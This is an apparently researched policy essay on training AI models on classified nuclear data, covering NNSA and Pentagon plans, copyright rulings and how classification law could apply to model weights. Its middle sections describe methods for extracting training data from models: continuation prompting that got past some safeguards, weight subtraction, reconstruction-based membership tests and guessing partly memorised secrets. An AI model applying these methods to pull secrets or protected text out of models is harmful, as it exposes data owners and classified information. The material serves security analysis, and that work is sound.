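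According to the procurement database HigherGov, NNSA used a 2025 request for information, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security*, to ask what companies could offer for fine-tuning, training and running models in classified settings. NNSA also asked how to prepare scientific data for training, how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models that use its data, who should govern shared data, and what everything would cost. The request is the clearest public sign that NNSA is considering training with outside companies. However, such requests only collect ideas, and no public contract for this training appears to have followed since responses closed on 23 January 2026.

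According to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*, NNSA had already given Amazon a smaller job by then, a $10 million "Genesis Demonstrator" to test basic AI concepts in a classified cloud. It is part of a $30 million contract that runs until 2027. In June 2026, NNSA and Amazon opened a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, the first with agency-wide authorisation for such data. The cloud will host the agency's first Genesis work, along with engineering, simulation and data analysis. The announcement does not mention training language models.

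The cloud could weaken the case for federated training, at least for information up to the Secret level. NNSA wants to use it to connect its scattered sites in one secure system with common tools. If the laboratories can put documents there and control who reads them, they could run retrieval across all three collections, or train a single model in one place without exchanging weights. Rules and habits that keep documents at one site would still apply, because access to a shared system does not establish a need to know.

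In September 2026, the head of NNSA wrote that Genesis would draw on the government's classified datasets to improve warhead designs and speed up production. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes a project that used a commercial frontier model on classified computers cut off from outside networks. The model helped to design Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. The laboratories had licensed the model, with safeguards configured for national security work. Williams describes use of the model, as at Venado, rather than training. Carlson's team is adapting its federated system for Genesis to train models of the equations that govern physical processes, not language models.

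### The Pentagon's plan and users with different clearances

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that Defense Department officials were discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The source was an unnamed defence official, and the department did not comment. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the training would use a copy of a model in an accredited data centre, that the department would keep ownership of the data, and that company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

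The examples in these reports, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, generally fall under the presidential classification order, not the Atomic Energy Act. The plan is therefore only an analogy for nuclear data, but it is a close one because a company would bring in a commercial model and secrets would go into its weights.

No public report since March shows that this training has begun. The agreements that followed in May were for running models on classified networks. Martin (2026) counted seven companies in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, and DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work away from Anthropic's models after a dispute over safeguards. She also mentions "military-tuned"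 models, but in connection with GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. The move would have been harder if the department had already trained Anthropic's models on classified data, because none of that training would have carried over to another company's models.

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a different concern in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. He worries less about secrets reaching the public, since the military would have its own versions of the models, than about them reaching the wrong people inside the department. If everyone uses the same model, someone without the right clearance could receive information from a more secret document, such as the identity of an operative, an example given in a summary by daily.dev. Fortune (2026) describes a growing market for tools that let the government use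 AI without exposing information to the wrong people through training.

A trained model has no equivalent of the permission check in retrieval. Suppose only people in Building 12 may know about the lentil soup, and an engineer has trained a model on the canteen menu. When someone from Building 9 asks about lunch, the model uses the same weights as it would for anyone else. A developer can train the model to refuse, or add a filter that checks its answers, but both would have to recognise the secret however the question or answer is worded. The same problem would arise in a model trained on nuclear weapons data even if every user had a Q clearance, because people with the same clearance don't all have a need to know the same information.

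One solution is to admit only people who are allowed to see everything in the training set. This is simple and safe, but it excludes most of the staff who would benefit. Another is to train a separate model for each combination of permissions a user might hold. Three groups of secrets would require up to seven models, and ten groups would require up to 1,023. Training one adapter per group would reduce the 1,023 models to ten small files, but adapters trained separately may not work well together, and someone would have to test the combinations.

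It would be cheaper to train one model only on documents that all its users may read and leave the rest to retrieval. A newcomer could ask the model about the basics of weapons engineering, and the retrieval software would check permissions before looking up anything more sensitive. But the training set would then exclude the documents that the laboratories cannot share, which were the reason for building Chandler.

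## Experiments on recovering training data from weights

Whether the laboratories can safely exchange or store a model like Chandler depends on how much of its training text someone could extract from the weights. Nobody has published a test of this on a model trained on Restricted Data. The evidence comes from experiments with novels, news stories, mathematics problems and strings of random tokens, so it applies to a weapons archive only by analogy.

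### Wording, facts and skill

A model trained on the canteen sentence from Building 12 might reproduce it word for word, which is verbatim memorisation. It might instead retain only the fact, and be able to tell someone in French that Thursday is the day for lentil soup but not reproduce the original sentence. A model trained on 10,000 canteen menus might learn a general skill that doesn't come from any one document, such as planning a good menu for a canteen that appears in none of them.

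Researchers mostly test for verbatim memorisation because it is the easiest to score. A program can compare the model's output with the original, and a long exact match is almost impossible to explain by chance. Testing for facts requires questions and an answer key, and testing for skills requires an expert judge. Wording matters most to a novelist, but a weapons laboratory gains little from keeping a report's wording secret if its findings get out. Experiments on verbatim text therefore probably understate the laboratory's risk.

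Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memory from skill by treating the model as a compression program. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. In the canteen example, training raised the probability of "lentil" from 0.001 to 0.9, which cut its cost from about 10 bits to 0.15. Part of such a saving may come from general knowledge, since canteens often serve soup. The researchers therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents what anyone could predict from the general pattern:

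memorised bits = log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)

where x is the whole text and a negative result counts as zero. A model that can add two numbers has not necessarily memorised the sum, and this formula gives it no credit for memory if the reference model can add too. That is sensible for measuring privacy, but it leaves out the general lessons that a weapons laboratory may also need to protect.

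### How much a model can hold

To find the limit, Morris and his co-authors trained small models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Any improvement in predicting them must therefore come from memorization. As they added more data, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights. The figure usually quoted is 3.6 bits per weight.

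At that rate, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Sandia's initial share of the Chandler data, 150 million tokens, is about 0.6 gigabytes of plain text, or a sixth of that capacity. Storing it takes much less room than that, because the base model can already predict most ordinary English. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, each token takes 3 bits and the whole set takes about 56 megabytes, less than 2 per cent of the capacity.

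These numbers are an upper limit on what Chandler could contain. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight model on about 15 trillion tokens, so other text had already taken up much of its capacity before it was trained on any laboratory documents. The random-token experiments also repeat their data far more than normal training does. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) went over each sequence many thousands of times in its longest runs, whereas the published Chandler runs went over their text twice. Morris and his co-authors found that with real text, unlike with random tokens, a model whose capacity is full starts to replace the details of particular passages with general patterns, and memorisation falls. The models behind the 3.6 figure had at most about 7 million weights, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is a large extrapolation.

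Facts seem to take up more room than random tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which researchers derived using invented facts. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model could still hold 2 gigabytes of facts.

Adapters hold much less because they are small. Tan and his co-authors measured 2 to 3.4 bits per adapter parameter, against 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained the whole of the same small model. A rank-16 adapter on all the main weight matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 42 million parameters, enough to hold roughly 10 to 18 megabytes. It could not hold all of Sandia's 56 megabytes word for word, however long the training ran, but it might hold a few thousand of the 15,000 reports. An operator could cap the amount of text that might leak by choosing a small adapter, but this limit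 is crude because the most sensitive facts in an archive might fit into a few kilobytes.

### Books from finished models

Researchers have also tried to get text out of finished models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models of the time on thirteen books. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

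| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Did they have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how easily they leak training data. As a check, they tried to extract a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and failed. The models were evidently recalling the older books, not just imitating them well.

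Harry Potter was also an unusually good target. The researchers mostly picked books that another model was already known to have memorised, but most of their attempts still recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. None of the four models passed the opening test on *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. Most laboratory reports are more like an obscure novel than Harry Potter, since few people have copied or quoted them.

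But a thief with the weights would have an easier job than these researchers, who could only query the model through a company's service. The thief would face no filters on the model's answers and could control how it picks each token. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cooper and others that recovered whole books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short passage. That model is closely related to the largest one the Chandler team used.

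A model that has not memorised a text may still write a convincing substitute. Asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced a scene very like the one in the novel. In the book, a tall, gaunt figure with "flesh pale as milk" steps out of the trees. The model's figure is also tall and gaunt, but its armour is pale instead of its flesh, and its eyes glow blue. The researchers did not count this as extraction, and they could tell the difference because they had the book to compare it with.

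Someone who extracts a supposed weapons report has nothing to compare it with. The model may get the structure of an argument right and make up a measurement, or attach a real result to the wrong experiment. Because it has also learned a lot of public physics, its mistakes would tend to be physically plausible. It might take an expert to notice them, and some would show up only in an experiment. This makes stolen weights less useful than stolen documents, though a country with its own weapons physicists would be much better able to tell what is true.

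### Subtracting the base model

If a laboratory fine-tunes an open model, someone who steals the new weights can download the original model and subtract its weights from the stolen ones. This removes much of what the two models share, such as their knowledge of French, algebra and novels, and leaves the change that the laboratory's training made. The thief then has to interpret the effect of perhaps 150 million tokens instead of 15 trillion.

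The difference is still just a list of billions of small numbers. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested how much someone could learn from it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, to sort news stories into four topics. They then took a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and had a program pick 1,000 that would together push the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. The program worked out the direction from

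difference = w_fine-tuned − w_base

and looked for passages whose combined training steps pointed the same way. It used the fine-tuned model to label each passage with a topic.

The researchers judged the selected passages by training a new model on them. It sorted news stories with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 66 per cent for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for one trained on the real stories. On a harder task with 14 categories, the figures were 60, 40 and 88 per cent respectively. The researchers also tried a 3-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on general web text and measured its perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. Perplexity was 3.3 with random passages, 2.3 with the selected ones and 2.0 with the real data.

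The difference between the two sets of weights was enough to recover much of the effect of the training data, but not the data itself. The program could only choose from text it already had, and in the Llama test its choices were barely more similar to the real training text than random ones were. Applied to a model trained on classified nuclear data, the same method might find open physics papers that produce some of the same skill. It would not reproduce a secret report, because no public collection contains one.

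The method worked better when the researchers made the original news stories a larger share of the pool. This suggests that if some of the real data leaked, an attacker could use the weights to pick out genuine training documents from a larger collection.

A disadvantage of building on open models such as Llama and Nemotron is that a thief who steals the trained weights can compare them with the public original. If a laboratory trained a copy of a closed commercial model instead, the thief would also need to steal the company's original. The original might be easier to steal than the laboratory's copy, however, since the company also has to run it outside the classified network.

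### Checking whether a known document was used

An attacker who already has a document can try to find out whether it was in the training set. A foreign intelligence service that doesn't know whether an alleged American report is genuine could use a stolen model trained on a secret archive to help find out.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) presents the Active Data Reconstruction Attack, a test of whether a model was trained on a given document. The test splits the document in two, shows the model the first part, and trains the model further by rewarding continuations that resemble the second part or one of several decoys. Documents the model has seen before should be easier for it to reconstruct than new ones. Such tests are usually scored by the chance that a text from the training set ranks above one from outside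 it, with 50 per cent equivalent to guessing.

The attack scored 85.9 per cent on competition mathematics problems that the researchers had added during fine-tuning, compared with 72.7 per cent for sampling continuations without the extra training and 78.3 per cent for the best of the standard tests. The attack scored 98.4 per cent when the training text consisted of worked answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 60.6 per cent on a difficult set of Wikipedia articles from a model's pretraining data, which is not much use for deciding whether a single document was in the training data.

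The attack recovers much less text than its name suggests. For the mathematics problems, the average continuation contained about 12 per cent of the phrases in the hidden part, up from 6 per cent without the extra training. Because the attacker needs the hidden text to calculate the rewards, the method can help confirm that a document was in the training data but cannot discover one the attacker has never seen.

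Even so, the experiment makes it harder for a laboratory to show that its model is safe, because the extra training brought out traces that ordinary sampling had missed. A security team could question a model for weeks, find nothing secret in its answers, and still not know what someone with the weights and a better method would find.

### What makes recovery easier

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research finding that the number of facts a model can hold rises with its size and with the number of times it is trained on them. Repetition within an archive adds to the repetition from multiple training passes. If training makes two passes, the model is trained twice on a sentence that appears in one report, but 600 times on a finding that 300 reports restate, in many different wordings. The model may then have learned the finding very well while being unable to quote any of those reports.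 Removing duplicate files before training would not remove a finding that hundreds of people have described in their own words, and such findings are likely to be among the most important in the archive.

Larger models can store more, and the largest Chandler version has 70 times as many weights as the smallest. In the reconstruction experiments, mathematics problems from the training data were somewhat easier to recover from a model with 13 billion weights (a score of 89.5 per cent) than from one with 7 billion (85.9 per cent).

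The stage of training matters too. Yin and colleagues found fine-tuning data easier to recover than pretraining data, probably because little training follows to overwrite it. The comparison is loose, since the models and kinds of text were different. But it fits the capacity results, because a fine-tuning set is usually small relative to the model's capacity, while pretraining data far exceeds it. Morris and colleagues concluded in their capacity paper that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was included. That conclusion is much less reassuring for a laboratory that fine-tunes on a few thousand reports than for someone whose web page is one among billions.

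The training method may make the biggest difference. Tan and colleagues hid secret numbers in the answers of a training set and trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answer, stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it can only reward answers the model produces, and the model almost never produced the secret number by chance.

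The 60 per cent result also shows how partial memorization can help an attacker. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits. If the model has stored 60 per cent of the information about every number, about 10.6 bits are missing, and the attacker has to try only about 1,600 values. The same average could mean that the model has stored some numbers completely and others not at all. Either way, counting only the secrets that a model outputs correctly at the first attempt would understate the leak.

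The Chandler team used both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the adapter result holds for full-sized models, most of the specific content in the laboratories' documents would have entered the weights through continued pretraining. A laboratory could try to improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning alone and leave the facts in a retrieval system, but it would then give up the widely scattered knowledge it hoped to gain by training on the archive.

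### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of the works used to train it, partly because the claimants had made different arguments.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, as was showing them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The main evidence was that ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to very simple questions, such as what the refrain of a song was. The texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data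 inside the model (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under British law. Mrs Justice Smith rejected this, writing that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy and they do not store an infringing ..." (quoted in the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin). However, William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty had not claimed that the model stored its photographs. Getty's argument was that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. The judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence of memorised pictures comparable to the memorised lyrics in the Munich case.

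The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because a model can store some works almost completely and hardly anything of others, as the book experiments showed. A court's answer may therefore depend on which works the claimant picks and whether anyone can extract them. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the underlying facts. A model that explained a secret finding in new words might contain no copy of the report under copyright law, but the definition of Restricted Data covers the information however it is worded.

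Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA in another case, against the music generator Suno, as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). Getty got permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was a new and important point that the Court of Appeal should consider, and Getty was due to argue it there in 2026.

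## Whether a trained model is Restricted Data: the Progressive case and current rules

A model might contain Restricted Data even if nobody trained it on anything secret. The only American court to directly test the born secret doctrine applied it to a magazine article based largely on public sources.

### The Progressive case

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to look into the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees, with the Department of Energy's permission, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

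The magazine sent the article to the department on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details, according to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials decided that a significant part of it was Secret/Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

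In *‘Born Classified’*, the media lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government's theory required only that the article fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher have, in the Act's words, "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The theory applied even if nobody had leaked anything.

The magazine mainly argued that the information was already public. The government replied that much of it was not, and that publication could be harmful even where the pieces were public. It saw the danger in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". An expert for the magazine used one of the physicist Hans Bethe's articles on the hydrogen bomb as a source, but Bethe said in a sworn statement for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts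 in Morland's manuscript.

Judge Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill it had taken to ask the right questions and pick out the relevant facts. He compared Morland's work to that of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some "blind alleys", though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. He first proposed a panel of five mediators, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press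 freedom, but that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

The Progressive asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction after a researcher found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren refused because the government had declassified the reports by mistake. On 16 September, a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter about the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The Justice Department gave up its effort to suppress the articles the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The magazine's editor put its legal costs at $150,000. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal without an opinion, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

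The case therefore settled very little. To issue a preliminary injunction, Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, notes that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never considered the born secret doctrine. The doctrine stands mainly because nobody has challenged it since.

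### Information and matter

The Department of Energy classifies information first and then the things that carry it. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs nuclear classification, defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium. "Matter" covers documents, electronic files and any other representation of information in any physical form. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. As of July 2026, these definitions did not mention AI models, but a file of weights is an electronic file and therefore matter. Strictly speaking, the weights themselves would not be Restricted Data, but they might contain or reveal it. The laboratory would then have to protect them as it would a secret report.

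A model can contain a secret without revealing it, as a locked notebook does, if it has memorised a finding that nobody has managed to extract. It can also reveal a secret that was in none of its training documents by working it out. Taylor's photograph similarly revealed the power of the explosion to him, although the number was not in the picture.

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, tries to apply the law to models. It suggests that weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them, as with a model that anyone can download. In that case, the whole model might be secret, or only the weights responsible for the nuclear information. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and can block dangerous answers, only the outputs might be secret.

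It is hard to see how anyone could classify only some of the weights, except in a separate adapter trained only on secret reports. Distinguishing between open and closed models would also make the same file secret when a company published it but not while the company kept it on a server. Storing a document securely does not usually change its classification, and decisions under Part 1045 depend on the harm an unauthorised release would do, however well the owner guards the file. Someone who stole the weights would also have them without the filter.

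The distinction makes more sense as an account of when a company breaks the law. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data, and a company whose filter works has not communicated any. Zhang and Henderson also argue that a developer might struggle to deny having "reason to believe" that disclosure would do harm. Warren treated this as settled once he had found the information dangerous, and developers such as Anthropic have publicly warned that their models may eventually pose nuclear risks. But the department had told The Progressive's editors exactly what it objected to before it sued them. A general warning about future models is much weaker evidence of what a developer knew about a particular answer.

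### Three possible rules

Officials could use at least three methods to decide whether a model is Restricted Data, and these give different results for a model trained on a secret archive and for a commercial model trained on public text.

| Rule | Model trained on secret reports, not yet tested | Commercial model that works out a secret from public text |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance: the weights take the highest classification in the training data | Classified from the start | Unclassified |
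| Recovery: the weights are classified only if someone can get a secret out of them | Unknown | Classified, if the secret is recoverable |
| Output: only the model's answers can be classified | Unclassified weights, but each answer needs a review | Unclassified weights, but an answer that gives the secret is classified |

The inheritance rule is the easiest to apply, because an official needs only the list of training documents. It resembles the department's treatment of new reports based on old ones. Part 1045 describes a source document as one whose classified information someone has "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form into new matter", and training arguably does one of those things. But a new report that uses only the unclassified paragraphs of a secret one can be unclassified. The inheritance rule is stricter, because a model trained on a million public papers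 and one secret report would be secret even if it saw that report only once and retained nothing from it.

The rule would also not have covered Morland's article, since he compiled it without access to classified documents. A government that relied on inheritance alone would have no claim over a commercial model that reached the same concepts without such access. That might be a sensible policy, but it would abandon the born secret doctrine, which only Congress or the courts could do.

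The recovery rule is closest to the words "contains or reveals", but the reconstruction experiments showed that a failed attempt to recover a secret is weak evidence that none can be recovered. A model's status could also change without any change to the file. A laboratory might release weights in March that nobody could extract a secret from, and someone might publish a better extraction method in June, when the laboratory could no longer recall the copies.

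It is also hard to say what counts as recovery. Warren mentioned Taylor as someone who had gained knowledge "without access to classified information", so he evidently did not regard the photograph as classified, even though an expert could calculate a secret from it. One could say the same of a model that knows only public physics and reaches a secret because an expert guides it step by step and supplies the missing idea. If a user with no training asks a short question and the model supplies the idea itself, it is much more natural to say that the weights reveal the secret. As models get better at long chains of reasoning, more cases will be like the second one. Zhang and Henderson worry about models approaching the level of an undergraduate physicist, which the best models have since passed.

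The best argument for the output rule is that the law already treats people this way. A retired weapons designer remembers many secrets, and the government forbids the designer to disclose them but doesn't classify the designer. Unlike a person, however, a model can be copied. Under the output rule, a laboratory could put a nuclear-trained model on the internet and break no classification rule until the model gave someone a classified answer. The rule can work only for a model that stays under its operator's control, and even then the operator has to catch every classified answer.

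### Combining harmless facts

Inheritance can also set the level too low, because many harmless documents can together reveal a secret. Part 1045 provides for classification by association, in which two or more unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them in a particular way, as with the delivery schedule and the staff rota. Under the same part, combining classified facts can raise their level. Morland's article is easiest to understand as a case of association, since the government objected to concepts appearing together.

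Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar pieces of information when their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to make the collection classified. For example, one day's catering order for Building 12 reveals nothing, but thirty years of orders might show when the workforce doubled, and so when a secret project began.

A training set is almost by definition a compilation, because someone has selected the documents, and a more complete collection makes a more useful model. If a laboratory trained a model on 15,000 unclassified reports about one narrow subject, a classification officer might decide that both the collection and the model were Secret. Training destroys the arrangement of the documents but can strengthen the connections between them, which matter most for association. Distillation raises the same problem. A reviewer could check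 50,000 answers from a nuclear-trained model one at a time and approve each as unclassified, yet a second model trained on all of them might still reveal something secret.

Officials are not allowed to label individual paragraphs of a document classified by compilation, because the whole is more sensitive than any part. This is one of the few rules for paper documents that fits model weights unchanged, since nobody can label parts of a model.

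### Who would decide, and what happens in the meantime

Derivative classifiers make most classification decisions. They are employees, often of the laboratories' contractors, who have taken special training and may classify documents only in their own field. They compare a document with a classification guide, which lists the facts that are classified and their level, or with an older document whose paragraphs are already marked. They do not decide which facts ought to be classified. They may classify by association, but may classify by compilation only if a guide covers that collection.

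This procedure assumes that the classifier can read the document. For model weights, a classifier could instead read the training records, question the model or rely on an instruction for classifying models. If no guide covers the case, the question goes to the department's Office of Classification. Its director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies, and 90 days from receiving the material to announce a decision on new information. Until then, the laboratory must protect the material at least as Secret/Restricted Data.

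Anything that might contain Restricted Data must also be protected at its highest potential level until someone reviews it. In practice, an untested model therefore comes close to inheriting the classification of its training data. If the training set includes Top Secret reports, the laboratory has to treat the weights as Top Secret until a classifier decides otherwise. It can handle them as a working paper, the category for drafts, but a classifier must review a working paper once it leaves the group that produced it, goes into a permanent file or is more than 180 days old. The 180 days restart after each change, so a model in continual training might remain a draft for years, although this seems unintended.

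The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) requires officials to identify the relevant guidance, or approve the use of source documents, for any work in a classified subject area that may produce classified documents or material. If the Chandler team trained on Restricted Data, someone should have decided before training began how to classify the resulting weights. No public account describes such a decision.

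Part 1045 also covers commercial developers, because it applies to anyone who generates matter that potentially contains Restricted Data. They must have the department review such matter before releasing it to the public. Read literally, this means a company that suspects its model can work out nuclear secrets should submit the weights for review before publishing them. But a company with no cleared staff would struggle to judge whether its model can do this, because it cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

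If the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy classifies information that a company generated on its own, the department must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice need not give details, but if journalists or a rival government could connect it to a particular model, they would learn that the model had got something right. For much the same reason, Part 1045 forbids people with access to Restricted Data to comment on suspected secrets that appear in the open literature. In 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's own statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. An official decision about a model could likewise confirm a secret that someone had extracted from it.

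### The 2025 and 2026 rules on AI

Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March, bans federal staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to a network not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). The ban also applies to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification across the government, advises agencies to consult their technical and classification staff before allowing either kind of information on an AI system.

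ISOO distinguishes "open" systems, which may adjust their internal parameters in response to new information, from "closed" ones, which stay fixed until a developer changes them. (Elsewhere in AI, an "open" model is one that anyone can download.) This is the closest its notice comes to addressing training, but ISOO sets no separate rule for either type and doesn't say how the adjusted parameters should be classified. The notice is also based on the presidential order, which does not govern Restricted Data. An agency could train a model on classified information inside an accredited network, fully comply with the notice, and still not know how to label the result.

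The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Policy P 203.1, 2025) requires staff and contractors to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model, put in a prompt or use to create an output. Anyone unsure whether information is classified must ask a derivative classifier or another classification specialist before entering it. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled information, staff must follow the existing procedures for spills. The policy also requires controls on access to a model, and to its training and fine-tuning, that match the sensitivity of the data.

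The access requirement comes close to making a model inherit the classification of its training data. If the data is Secret, only people the department would trust with Secret data should use the model. But the department does not say that the weights take on the data's marking, and a model can have restricted access without being classified. The policy also excludes research and AI in national security systems, a term that generally covers classified networks. Chandler could fall under both exclusions. The department's older orders on classified information still apply in those cases, but they were written for documents and materials in general.

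Classification guides may already include more specific instructions on trained weights that the public cannot see, because Part 1045 requires agencies to limit even unclassified guides to people with a need to know.

### Weights and free speech

A company or university that wanted to release its own model would have a free-speech claim, but a weapons laboratory has no such claim to publish a model trained on its own archive. The strength of the claim might depend on what the government tried to restrict. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms that people write to train models but not the weights. They rely on a 1990s dispute over Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Daniel Bernstein, objected to needing a government licence to publish it. The courts treated his source code, which programmers write and read, as speech. The appeals court did not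 extend this to object code, the version that a machine runs. Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, because people don't discuss a trillion numbers one by one.

However, they expect the courts to protect a model's outputs as the speech of its users. So the output rule, which looks the least burdensome for developers, would require the government to act where its constitutional position is weakest.

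The comparison with object code is less convincing when the weights contain recoverable text. A compressed file of Morland's article would also look like meaningless numbers, but anyone who posted it online would be publishing the article. The better the government's evidence that a secret can be extracted from the weights, the more releasing them looks like publishing the secret. The government would then have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which it failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb met this standard. Another court might not think that releasing the weights did, particularly if the secret had come from public sources and other models could produce it too.

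Courts have been more willing to restrict software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite the case of Alavi, an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona let the charges stand in 2008.

A requirement to submit models for review before release would probably count as a licensing system, which is easier to defend than an outright ban. It would still need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Clear standards would be the hardest of these to provide for nuclear information, because most of the developers who would have to comply cannot see the guides that define what is secret.

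## Weapons simulation codes as a precedent: the Wen Ho Lee case

The weapons laboratories have long used programs called weapons codes to simulate nuclear explosions. Like a model trained on classified data, these codes turn secret data into numbers inside a usable tool. In 1999 the government prosecuted a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, for copying a large collection of them, and the court record shows in unusual detail how officials classified each part.

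### How a weapons code works

The glossary in the *Indictment* of Lee, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, separates the material into source code, input files and data files. Source code is the human-readable instructions for calculating how an explosion develops. An input file, or "input deck", describes one device's dimensions, its materials and their condition before detonation. Data files record how materials behave at different temperatures and densities.

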